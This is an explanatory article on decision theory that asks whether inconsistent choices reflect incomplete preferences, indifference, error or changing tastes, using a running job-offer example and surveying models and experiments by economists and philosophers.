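# Indecision and incomplete preferences as causes of inconsistent choice

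## What does it mean to have no settled preference?

A person has two job offers. On Monday she says she would take the first. On Tuesday, having learned nothing new about either, she says she would take the second. She may prefer one of the jobs and have made a mistake on one of the days, or her tastes may have changed overnight. She may also have no ranking of the two jobs, in which case something other than her preferences, such as her mood or the order in which she heard the offers, determines her answer each time. Economists and philosophers call preferences with this kind of gap incomplete.

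The cause of the inconsistency matters to anyone who infers what people want from what they choose. Economists do this when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off. So does a preference learner, a statistical or AI system that infers a person's wants from her choices or comparisons. If she has a ranking and one of her two answers was a slip, asking her another hundred times should reveal the ranking. If she has no ranking, the hundred answers will show only how often she chooses each job, which may be poor evidence of which job is better for her.

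### Equally good, or not ranked

A preference relation is a collection of a person's pairwise judgments. A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent if both hold, meaning she judges them exactly equally good.

Standard theory puts two conditions on a person's preferences, where A ≽ B means that she considers A at least as good as B. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) defines completeness as the requirement that, for any two options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Economists often define rationality as meeting both conditions. If her preferences are incomplete, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds for at least one pair, and those two options are incomparable for her, though someone else might rank them at once.

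Doubts about completeness date back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory and conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can state neither a preference nor indifference. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that it, like the others, describes real people badly, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for ideal ones. Karni and Vierø (2022), who quote both passages in *Comparative Incompleteness*, add a medical example. One treatment offers a patient 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life, and the other offers 15 years at 90 percent. A patient who multiplied years by quality would get 14 and 13.5 and choose the first. But she need not accept that formula, and without one like it she may be unable to say which treatment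 she prefers.

Indifference and incomparability look much the same from the outside, since in both cases a person cannot name a better option. The difference shows up when a third option is introduced. Under Karni and Vierø's definitions, two options are indifferent when every option strictly better than either one is also strictly better than the other. They are incomparable when neither is strictly better than the other, but some third option is strictly better than only one of them. Indifference therefore requires an exact tie, which any improvement to either option would break.

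### The small-improvement test

Suppose the person with the job offers evaluates them in two ways. The first gives most weight to money and advancement, and the second gives most weight to life outside work. She scores job A, job B, and job A+, which is A with slightly higher pay.

| Job | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| A+ | 10.5 | 5.5 |

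Suppose also that she prefers one job to another only when both evaluations rank it higher. She then prefers A+ to A, since extra pay is worth something on either view. She does not rank A against B, because A scores higher on the first evaluation and B scores higher on the second. She does not rank A+ against B either, because A+ scores 10.5 to B's 6 on the first evaluation but, even with the extra pay, only 5.5 to B's 9 on the second.

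The small-improvement test relies on this pattern. It starts with two options, neither of which seems better to a person, and checks whether she prefers one of them once it is slightly improved. If A and B had been exactly equal, she would have preferred A+ to B after the raise. She did not, so they were not equal. They are not nearly equal either, because A would have to gain 4 points on both evaluations, reaching (14, 9), before she found it at least as good as B, and lose 4 points on both, reaching (6, 1), before she found B at least as good as A. Karni and Vierø use the same idea to measure incompleteness. For a given lottery, they find the lowest and highest sure sums of money that the person cannot rank against it. The difference between the two sums measures how incomplete her preferences are at that lottery, and it is zero if her preferences are complete.

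*Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the test to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. In the best-known example, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and concluded that such careers are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang used the same pattern as a step in arguing for a fourth positive relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par".

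Van Hees and colleagues show that the step from "the raise did not decide it" to "A and B are incomparable" is valid if and only if the person's ranking of the three jobs meets one condition, which is part of transitivity: if A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then A+ must be better than B. They find parallel arguments for a slight worsening and for a neutral change, each relying on a different part of transitivity. Their neutral case is a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and strictly prefers the second to a Wagner opera, but does not prefer the first to it. The inference here requires that if the first concert tied with both the opera and the second concert, then the opera and the second concert would also tie.

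Someone who gives up that piece of transitivity can keep a complete ranking. She can hold that A+ is better than A and that B is equal to each of them. Her strict preferences don't form a cycle, so in every choice among the three jobs, some job is at least as good as all the others. Because such a ranking is possible, van Hees and colleagues reject the small-improvement argument as a proof of incompleteness. The pattern shows only that her ranking is not both complete and transitive.

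If the pattern does point to a failure of rationality, the failure may belong to the person whose ranking is complete. To her, A is as good as B, B is as good as A+, and A+ is better than A. She would swap A+ for B, swap B for A, and then pay a little to get A+ back, ending where she began with less money. A condition known as Suzumura consistency forbids such loops, in which at least one preference is strict. Where it holds, at least one pair among the three jobs must be incomparable, though it may be B and A+ rather than A and B. The incomplete reading still leaves a workable standard of choice, which is to avoid any option if you strictly prefer another available one. With all three jobs available, this standard rules out A and permits both A+ and B.

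*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument works only for people who already have an independent reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. This is logically correct and matches what van Hees and colleagues prove. But the job example suggests such a reason. She would react the same way to a raise worth one point, two, or three. If her preferences are complete, she must judge B exactly as good as the job at every one of these salaries, while also judging the job better with each larger raise. That is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "exactly as good". Real people may also violate both transitivity and completeness at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports the two violations together in its experimental data, and notes that nobody has yet tested a model that drops both conditions against evidence.

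Another objection accepts the test but disputes whether such gaps exist. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats insensitivity to small improvements as a defining feature of incomparability, and argues that incomparability cannot occur in how good lives are for the people who live them. One of its premises is that one gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The conclusion is about goodness, so a person deciding between two jobs might still have gaps in her preferences even if goodness had none.

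### Many utilities and many beliefs

The rule "prefer only when both evaluations agree" is a small case of the multi-utility model. In its standard form the options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and the person holds a set U of utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state the model as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave it in 2004:

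p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U

Here p(z) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome z, and the sum over all outcomes is the lottery's expected utility. If two functions in U disagree about which lottery is strictly better, the person reserves judgment, in Kurata and Nakamura's phrase. If U holds a single function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. The 2004 theorem is important because the formula follows from familiar conditions. Preferences that satisfy transitivity, continuity, and independence (blending two lotteries with the same third one does not change their ranking) must take this form, even if they are not complete.

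Kurata and Nakamura also take U to be convex, so that it includes every weighted average of the functions in it. In the job example, let w be the weight on the first evaluation. Job A then scores 5 + 5w and job B scores 9 − 3w, so A scores higher when w is above 0.5. Job A+ scores 5.5 + 5w, which is higher than B's score when w is above 0.4375. The raise therefore changes which job scores higher only for weights between 0.4375 and 0.5. B still scores higher than A+ at weights below 0.4375, so there is still no settled preference between them.

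Aumann's 1962 work on expected utility without completeness introduced the idea of a single utility function that gives one option a higher value than another whenever the person strictly prefers it. (Aumann (1964), a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, repaired one of the theorems, which was false as first stated but holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference.) Such a function fits every judgment she makes, but it also adds judgments that she does not make. The plain average of the two evaluations gives A 7.5, B 7.5 and A+ 8. It correctly puts A+ above A, but it also ties A with B and puts A+ above B, and she holds neither view. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, joined the two approaches by showing that the set U can always be built entirely from functions of Aumann's kind, though only the whole set shows which options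 she has not ranked against each other.

A person can also be sure of her tastes and unsure of the facts. That is the case Bewley (2002) modelled in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper in circulation since 1986. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In Bewley's model the person has one utility function and a set Π of probability distributions:

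x is preferred to y if and only if E<sub>π</sub>[x] > E<sub>π</sub>[y] for every π in Π

where E<sub>π</sub>[x] is the expected utility of x when π gives the probabilities. When Π shrinks to one distribution, completeness returns. The numbers for the jobs can serve here too, if one reads the two columns as two forecasts about which industry will grow. She knows what she wants from a job and cannot tell which forecast to trust.

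Bewley wanted to explain why people seldom bet with each other outside casinos and race tracks, even though orthodox theory implies that any two people who disagree about the chance of an event should be willing to. In his model, two people bet only if the lowest probability one gives the event exceeds the highest the other gives it. Someone who puts the chance of a recession between 30 and 60 percent will not bet against someone who puts it between 50 and 80, because the ranges overlap.

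Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate the two models with a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, or she may not know how much risk she is willing to bear. Better information about her health would help with the first problem but do little for the second. She may also have both problems. A later model by Galaabaatar and Karni covers that case by requiring agreement across every combination of a utility function and a probability distribution.

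### Gaps that may close and gaps that will not

Neither formula shows whether the gap is permanent. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called incompleteness tentative when more information or thought could still produce a ranking. He called it assertive when the person has finished thinking and concluded that the options cannot be ranked, typically because they serve values that she has no settled way of trading off. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) also stressed that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, and the employer's Friday deadline applies to both kinds of incompleteness.

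*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes the functions in a multi-utility set as plausible candidates for a person's own preferences, and the rankings shared by all of them as the ones she is confident about. That suits tentative incompleteness well, because one of the candidates may turn out to be hers. For assertive incompleteness, it seems better to say that both evaluations are already hers and neither will override the other.

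The two kinds of gap call for different behaviour, because waiting helps only someone who expects to form a ranking. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, model a person who dislikes having to choose between two options she does not expect to be able to rank. She would rather be given either one alone. Their extreme case is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live. They also point out that even a gap that could be closed in principle may stay open in practice, if the information will not arrive in time. So Sen's distinction does not simply separate gaps in belief from gaps in taste, since a forecast may stay doubtful past the deadline and an hour's thought may settle a question of taste.

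According to an old argument, the idea of having no settled preference is empty. If a person's preference just is what she chooses, then any choice reveals a preference, and a small bribe to switch will reveal whether it was a tie. Bewley accepts that this definition rules out incomparability, but he rejects the definition. He takes a preference to be part of a model that explains only some of a person's behaviour. Her choices between incomparable options may then be erratic, even intransitive, without making her irrational, because she was not pursuing a fixed goal when she made them. Bewley acknowledges that, on this view, "one cannot predict decisions from knowledge of preferences". A theory that allows incomplete preferences therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that people answer inconsistently, since other theories also explain that fact.

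### Four explanations of Monday and Tuesday

The most familiar explanation is error around a fixed ranking. The person has one utility function u and chooses with some noise. The usual formula is the Boltzmann or logit model:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))]

The number β measures how closely her choices follow her utility. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the better option almost always. For a given β, the probability that she chooses A over B depends only on the difference u(A) − u(B), the strength of her preference, so reversals are most common between options she finds nearly equal. If her true utility were the plain average of the two evaluations and β were 1, she would choose A over B half the time and A+ over B 62 percent of the time. A second explanation is that her tastes fluctuate, so that she has one complete ranking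 on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. If the weight w were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 each morning, she would choose A over B on half of all days and A+ over B on about 56 percent of them.

She might also be randomizing on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* cites experiments in which people gave different answers to a question they knew was being asked three times in a row. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the inconsistency and found that task difficulty did not explain it. Such behaviour makes sense if her preferences are complete and convex, so that a mixture of two options can be better than either one. Suppose she judges every prospect by the lower of its two evaluations, a cautious rule of the type that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed for uncertain beliefs. Job A is then worth 5 and job B is worth 6. A fair coin toss between them averages (8,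 7) on the two evaluations, so it is worth 7, more than either job. Her best mixture picks A with probability 3/8 and is worth 7.5. If A+ replaces A, the best probability is still 3/8. An observer who saw only how often she chose each job would see no response to the raise and might wrongly conclude that she had no ranking, although her choices follow a complete one.

On the last explanation, she has no ranking of A and B. Under the multi-utility model, the coin toss, at (8, 7), is incomparable with both jobs, so her preferences give her no reason to seek or avoid it. Her preferences also do not imply how often she will choose A, either before or after the raise. Predicting that requires an additional account of how people choose when their preferences do not settle the choice.

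## How can a missing ranking produce inconsistent choices?

A person who has not ranked two jobs will still pick one if an employer insists on an answer. Economists have proposed several rules for how people choose between unranked options. These rules lead to different kinds of inconsistency, and one leads to hardly any unless the person can toss a coin.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) takes this remark as the starting point for its experiments. The three jobs from the previous section show how this happens. The person prefers A+ to A because it is the same job with higher pay, but she ranks B against neither. Suppose she must choose one job from each pair on a questionnaire. If she chooses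 A+ over A, A over B (perhaps because A came first on the page), and B over A+, her answers form a cycle.

Her preferences contain no cycle. She has a preference only between A+ and A, and she answered the other two questions because the form didn't let her leave them blank. If she settles each of those two with a separate toss of a fair coin, one of the four equally likely sets of answers is cyclic, so she will look intransitive a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases her answers form an ordinary ranking of the three jobs, which an observer could easily mistake for a real one.

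### Choosing anything that is not worse

The most permissive rule, mentioned in the previous section, excludes only options that are strictly worse than another available option. Economists call the remaining options maximal, and among the three jobs they are A+ and B. Eliaz and Ok (2006) built a theory of choice around this idea in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, arguing against the common belief in economics that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete.

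The standard test of consistent choice is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let C(S) stand for the options a person is willing to choose from a menu S. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, set out the axiom and Eliaz and Ok's weaker version in parallel:

- Weak axiom: an option x on the menu S belongs in C(S) if, for *some* option y in C(S), she is willing to choose x from a menu that also contains y.
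- Weakened axiom: x belongs in C(S) if the same is true for *every* y in C(S).

The person with the job offers breaks the weak axiom. She is willing to take A when the alternative is B, and B is one of the jobs she would take from the full set of three, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take A from the full set too. She is not, because the full set includes A+. She satisfies the weakened axiom, which would require her to be willing to take A from the full set only if she were also willing to take A from some menu that included A+, and she never is.

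Eliaz and Ok's approach also separates indifference from incomparability without asking the person how she feels. Like Karni and Vierø, they treat a person as indifferent between two options only when both compare in the same way with every other option, so the approach amounts to the small-improvement test using only choices. The approach needs a suitable third option. If A and B were the only jobs, there would be no third job to tell them apart, and the definition would classify her as indifferent between them.

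Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, concludes that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. This conflicts with Eliaz and Ok less than it seems to. Which options are maximal depends only on the person's strict preferences, so an economist could call every gap in the ranking "indifference" and predict the same choices from every menu. Indifference would then not be transitive, which Eliaz and Ok's definition rules out. Anyone willing to accept intransitive indifference can resist the inference from choices, just as van Hees and colleagues resist the small-improvement argument.

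### Trading down and staying put

Being free to take any maximal option can leave a person worse off over a series of choices, even though it looks harmless in a single choice. Suppose she holds A+ and somebody offers her B for it, then A for B. Neither offer is worse than what she holds at the time, so she may accept both and end up with the job she started with minus the raise. She would then pay a small fee to get A+ back, which completes the loop that the previous section described for someone with a complete but intransitive ranking.

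Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the method as showing that an otherwise rational person who violates a supposed requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what would happen. The standard example is a person with cyclic preferences, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. She therefore prefers to make each trade in a series that loses her money.

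The person with the job offers is in a better position than the victim in the textbook version of the argument. That victim is supposed to end up losing money, whereas the person with the job offers could lose the raise but might not, because her preferences permit her to swap A+ for B and B for A without requiring either swap. Still, a theory of rational choice that lets someone give up money for nothing is missing something.

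Mandler supplies the missing part with a rule that a person keeps what she has unless she is offered something she strictly prefers. In the multi-utility model, a person holding s moves to x only if u(x) > u(s) for every utility function u in her set. Bewley had already built the same rule, which he called inertia, into his model of uncertain beliefs, where a person moves only if every probability distribution in her set favours the move. A person who follows the rule turns down B while she holds A+, so she never trades down to A through B.

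Mandler has defended this behaviour for two decades, including in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). In the *Introduction* to his book *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) gives a general guarantee that a person who always accepts offers she strictly prefers to her current holding, and whose strict preferences are transitive, will not end up with something worse than she could have reached by trading differently. Suppose she finished with h after passing up an option better than h. Because she only trades up, her holding when she passed up that option was either h or something worse. The option was therefore better than her holding at the time, and she would have accepted it under her rule.

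Someone who keeps what she has when she can't rank the alternatives will choose inconsistently. She picks A+ over B when she already has A+, and B over A+ when she already has B. An economist who defines preference as choice will infer that she is indifferent between A+ and B, and likewise between B and A. Since she always takes A+ over A, the economist will conclude that her preferences are intransitive. Mandler accepts this description but denies that the intransitivity is a fault, because these choices protect her from trading down.

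The rule also yields a gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose one of her evaluations values a free hour each week at $10 and the other values it at $30. She will give up an hour only for a payment that is high enough on both evaluations, so she asks for more than $30. She will buy an hour only at a price that is low enough on both, so she pays less than $10. In effect, she judges each change by the evaluation less favourable to it. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, derives the endowment effect (people demand more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it) and loss aversion from this kind of rational caution. Behavioural economists usually explain the same findings by letting a person's preferences shift with what she owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as many different agents, which makes it impossible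 to judge whether her decisions leave her better or worse off. His objection is a good reason to want an explanation with fixed preferences, but it is not evidence that incompleteness is the cause, because both explanations predict a similar gap between buying and selling prices.

The reply to the money pump is limited too, because it needs a status quo, and someone with two new job offers and no current job does not have one. Inertia cannot explain why she chooses offer A on Monday and offer B on Tuesday unless something made A feel like the default on Monday and B feel like the default on Tuesday.

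The guarantee also assumes that the offers she gets do not depend on what she holds. Suppose that anyone who takes job B will later be offered a promotion that scores 11 on her first evaluation and 10 on her second. The promotion beats both A, which scores 10 and 5, and B, which scores 6 and 9. If she holds A and follows the rule, she declines B and is never offered the promotion. If she knew about the promotion in advance, she could treat B as a step towards it, but then she would be ranking whole plans instead of just comparing B with what she has.

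She could also avoid the money pump without inertia, by swapping A+ for B and then refusing A because it is worse than the A+ she gave up. This leaves her freer than inertia does, though she has to remember A+. So the money-pump objection gives her a reason to coordinate her choices over time, but no reason to pick one way of doing so over another.

Mandler also uses trading sequences to distinguish indifference from incomparability. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), he counts two options as indifferent when swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. If she were indifferent between A+ and B, she would prefer B to A and would refuse to trade B for A. She can move from A+ to B to A only because B is unranked against both. Mandler adds that exact ties should be very rare once the theory allows for gaps in the ranking. When two people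 choosing a film each tell the other "you choose, I'm indifferent", he thinks they are more likely to be unable to rank the films than to find them exactly equally good.

### Coins and impulses

A person with no status quo might pick at random. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, examines how to choose in the absence of preference. The simplest random rule gives every maximal option the same chance, so the person picks A over B half the time and, after the raise, A+ over B half the time. A raise doesn't change these odds until it is large enough to make her prefer the raised option, which in the example takes 4 points on both evaluations.

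Choices between A+ and A distinguish this from error around a fixed ranking. In the Boltzmann example of the previous section, she picks A+ over B 62 percent of the time. The same formula makes her pick A+ over A only 62 percent of the time, because the utility difference is again half a point. So she would turn down a raise for the identical job 38 percent of the time, which is hard to believe. A person who tosses a coin between maximal options always picks A+ over A, but still tosses a coin between A+ and B.

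These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition says that if a person picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, she must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Here she always picks A+ over A and picks A over B half the time, so she would have to pick A+ over B every time, but she does so only half the time. The Boltzmann model always satisfies the condition.

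Equal chances can also break regularity, a separate and better-known condition under which adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a job A′ that scores 9.8 and 5.2, so that A′ is unranked against both A and B. She picks each a third of the time. If A+ is added, it beats A and A′, so she now picks only between A+ and B, and B's chance rises from a third to a half.

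She might instead act on whichever consideration is uppermost in her mind when she has to answer. Karni (2024), in *Irresolute choice behavior*, links incomplete preferences to choices made on this sort of passing impulse. A simple model draws the weight on her first evaluation uniformly from 0 to 1 each time, and she chooses accordingly. If A's score rises by r points on both evaluations, with r between 0 and 4, she picks it over B with probability (4 + r)/8. That is 50 percent with no raise and about 88 percent with a 3-point raise. For that raise, the coin rule still gives 50 percent, and the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1 gives 95 percent.

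An impulse of this kind generates exactly the same choice frequencies as the fluctuating tastes of the previous section, but the frequencies mean different things under the two explanations. If the person's tastes changed overnight, then on Tuesday B was better for her by her own standards, and someone who gave her A would have made a mistake. If she has no ranking and an impulse settled the choice, her preferences give no reason to regret having either job. We cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which explanation is right, though it might help to ask her whether she would like to reconsider.

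### Valuing each option by its least favourable evaluation

The cautious person of the previous section judges each option by its lowest evaluation. If she has to name one job, she always names B, both before and after the raise, because B's lowest score of 6 is above those of A and A+. Her rule removes the inconsistency that the others produce. Mandler's *Introduction* discusses such rules as a form of bias towards safety, where an option is safe if all the evaluations agree about it. Unanimous agreement does not rank a job scoring 7.4 on both evaluations against A or B, but the cautious person will take it over either of them.

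The inconsistency returns if she can choose randomly between A and B. Her best mixture, with a 3/8 chance of A, is worth 7.5, slightly more than even the safe job. Over many repetitions, she will therefore deliberately vary her answers.

*Deliberately Stochastic* contains a general theory of such behaviour, in which a person chooses among all the lotteries she could build by randomizing over a menu. Its central axiom, Rational Mixing, applies when the overall lottery she ends up with from one menu was also available from a second menu. In that case, nothing available from the first menu should dominate what she chose from the second, where dominating means offering better prospects at every level of winnings. The axiom also covers longer chains of menus linked in the same way. A person satisfies it if and only if she behaves as though she had a complete preference over lotteries and always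 picked the best available mixture.

The word "complete" matters here, since this is not a theory of incomplete preferences. The link comes from a special case of the model, which applies to money lotteries. The person has a set W of utility functions, and her value for a lottery p is

V(p) = min over v in W of v⁻¹(E<sub>p</sub>[v])

For each utility function v, she finds the sure sum of money exactly as good as the lottery, then takes the smallest of these sums. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) credits an earlier paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues with showing that this formula can complete an incomplete preference. On that reading, the person starts out unable to rank some options and uses this cautious rule to rank them.

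Choosing cautiously, by comparing the lower of each option's two scores, requires both evaluations to use a common scale, whereas unanimity depends only on how each evaluation orders the options. If she doubled every score on the second evaluation, A would become (10, 10) and B would become (6, 18). Each evaluation would still order the options the same way, but the cautious choice would switch from B to A. Converting the scores to sums of money solves this problem for lotteries over money. For jobs she would need some other common unit, and people who can't rank their options may not have one.

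Qiu's model counts every evaluation and penalizes disagreement among them. In his example, a person has two equally likely "selves". Option x gives one self an expected utility of 1 and the other 0, while option y gives both the same expected utility, which he varies. The person strictly prefers a mixture of x and y when y's expected utility is between about 0.27 and 0.5. At 0.4, the best mixture gives x a chance of about 41 percent, and that chance shrinks as y improves. Under the cautious rule, as the previous section showed, the chance of picking A stays at 3/8 after the raise. The theories therefore differ on whether a deliberate mixture should change when an option improves slightly.

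*Deliberately Stochastic* proves that, when the underlying preference is continuous, anyone who deliberately randomizes for reasons beyond breaking ties must violate regularity for some menus. For example, when A, B and the safe job are on offer, the cautious person mixes A and B, and A's share is 3/8. If B is removed, nothing offsets A's weak side, so she chooses the safe job every time. A's share falls to zero, whereas regularity requires that removing an option never lower another option's share. By contrast, models in which tastes fluctuate always satisfy regularity. A violation therefore counts against fluctuating tastes, but it does not establish deliberate mixing, because the equal-chances rule can also produce one.

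### What choice frequencies can show

Ok and Tserenjigmid give formal tests that use how often a person chooses each option to identify why her choices might vary. The tests cover three sources of variation: indifference, indecision, and experimentation, where a person knows what she likes best but occasionally tries something else.

A person passes the test for indifference if some complete and transitive preference ranks the options she sometimes picks from each menu as exactly the best ones on it. This holds if and only if her choices meet two conditions. First, if she sometimes picks an option from a menu, she must also sometimes pick it from any smaller menu drawn from that one that still contains the option. Second, if x is on a menu S and she sometimes picks x over *some* option that she sometimes picks from S, she must sometimes pick x from S. The test for indecision requires her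 to sometimes pick x from S only if she sometimes picks x over *every* option that she sometimes picks from S. This test allows for any lack of strict preference, including indifference, so everyone who passes the test for indifference also passes the test for indecision.

The experimentation test uses more of the data. It checks whether there is a complete preference under which her most frequent choice from each menu is among the best options there, and she never chooses a worse option more often than a better one. The preference must also rank one option above another if she chooses the first more often in every menu that contains both.

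The table applies the tests to four of their examples, relabelled with the three jobs and with the rate of experimentation set at 10 percent.

| | Tie between A+ and B | Rare lapse | B unranked | Trying things out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks A+ from A+ and A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Picks A+ from A+ and B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Picks B from A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Picks A+, B, A from all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
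| Passes indifference test | yes | yes | no | no |
| Passes indecision test | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Passes experimentation test | yes | yes | no | yes |

The "B unranked" column shows the job example with a fair coin. It passes only the indecision test. It fails the indifference test because B would have to tie with both A+ and A, but she always takes A+ over A, and it fails the experimentation test for much the same reason.

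The "rare lapse" column shows why Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions. This person picks A+ over B 99 times in 100. Her choices still pass the indifference test, which would mean a tie, because that test depends only on whether a probability is positive. They also pass the experimentation test, which would mean that A+ is better. The two readings would lead to different advice about which job to give her, and the tests cannot determine which is right.

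Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the person who cannot rank B picks A over A+ once in a hundred times because she misreads the form, and occasionally picks A from all three jobs for the same reason. Every probability is then positive, and anyone whose probabilities are all positive automatically passes the indifference test, including everyone who follows the Boltzmann model. A few slips can therefore change the result from indecision to possible indifference. She still fails the experimentation test, because she splits evenly between B and each of the others while favouring A+ over A. But real choice data always contain slips, so researchers will rarely see the sharp contrast in the table.

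A person can also pass the indecision test without any conflict between values. Ok and Tserenjigmid show this with a model in which she has a single utility function but cannot notice differences smaller than some threshold. Suppose A is worth 7.5, B 7.75 and A+ 8, and the threshold is 0.3. She notices that A+ is better than A but cannot tell B from either. If she tosses a coin between the jobs that are not noticeably worse than another on offer, her choice frequencies match the "B unranked" column exactly.

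Larger raises would distinguish a person who cannot detect small differences from one with two conflicting evaluations. Someone who notices a raise of half a point must have a threshold below half a point. If she cannot tell whether A or B is better, raising A by a full point must make it noticeably better than B. The person with conflicting evaluations would still be undecided after a raise of three points. Indecision that persists after one small raise is therefore weak evidence of conflict between values, and an experimenter should keep raising the pay to see how long the indecision lasts.

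Indecision is even harder to detect when the choices of many people are pooled. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study when a researcher who sees only the overall share choosing each option can work out what proportion of the population is of each type. They assume that she knows which options each type might choose but not how often. In their basic case, with choices from a single menu, she can do this in general only if every type can be matched with a different option that people of that type sometimes choose. Such a matching is impossible if some people prefer A+ to B, some prefer B to A+, and some do not rank them, because there are three types but only two options. If 60 percent choose A+, the undecided could be a small minority or nearly everyone. Adding A to the menu would not help, because none of the three types would ever choose it.

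## Can an experiment tell indecision from indifference, error and changing tastes?

Ann and Beth judge jobs A, A+ and B by the same two evaluations as before. Ann has a complete ranking at any moment, but her tastes change. Before each answer, she draws one of the evaluations at random and follows it. Beth prefers one job to another only when both evaluations favour it, and tosses a fair coin when they disagree.

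Ann's first evaluation ranks A+ above A above B, and her second ranks B above A+ above A. She therefore always takes A+ over A, and she takes B half the time when it is paired with either A+ or A. From all three jobs, she takes A+ half the time, B half the time and A never. Beth's frequencies are the same, so repeating these choices would not tell the two apart.

The match extends to any pair of jobs. If the evaluations agree, Ann and Beth both always take the better job, and if they disagree, each of them takes each job half the time. Larger menus can tell them apart. When the menu is A, B and the job A′ from the previous section, Ann never takes A′, because neither evaluation puts it first, while Beth takes it a third of the time. But if Beth tosses her coin between the two evaluations instead of between the jobs, she matches Ann on every menu, so an observer who doesn't know how she breaks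 a deadlock can't rely on larger menus either.

The dissertation *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* describes a general obstacle, which is that a person with complete preferences could also have picked whatever an undecided person picks when she has to choose. Ties are another possible cause of inconsistent choice, since someone who finds two options exactly equal has no reason to pick the same one twice. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed people the same menus repeatedly without feedback to examine whether ties could explain their changing answers. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to collect something besides a single chosen option.

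### Ticking several options, or none

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let people give more kinds of answer. Subjects in a laboratory at St Andrews saw 50 menus, each listing two, three or four of the same six options. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés or restaurants. Subjects could tick as many options on a menu as they liked. The 138 people in the forced-choice group had to tick at least one, while the 135 in the free-choice group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

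At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who received an option from it plus some cash. A subject who had ticked everything on that menu got a random option and £2.40. A subject who had ticked only some options made a final choice, and got £2.40 if she chose something she had ticked or £1.20 if she switched to something else. A subject who had postponed also made her choice at this point, and got £2.10. Postponing thus cost 30 pence and switching cost £1.20. Subjects learned nothing new about the gift cards before the final choice.

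Gerasimou compared each subject's answers with three rules. Under utility maximization, she ticks every option that ties for best. Under undominated choice, she ticks every maximal option (one that is not worse than another on the menu). Under dominant choice, she ticks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if no option is. Applied to the three jobs, the rules give these answers:

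| Menu | A and B tied, utility maximization | B unranked, undominated choice | B unranked, dominant choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | ticks both | ticks both | postpones |
| A+, A | ticks A+ | ticks A+ | ticks A+ |
| A+, B | ticks A+ | ticks both | postpones |
| A+, A, B | ticks A+ | ticks A+ and B | postpones |

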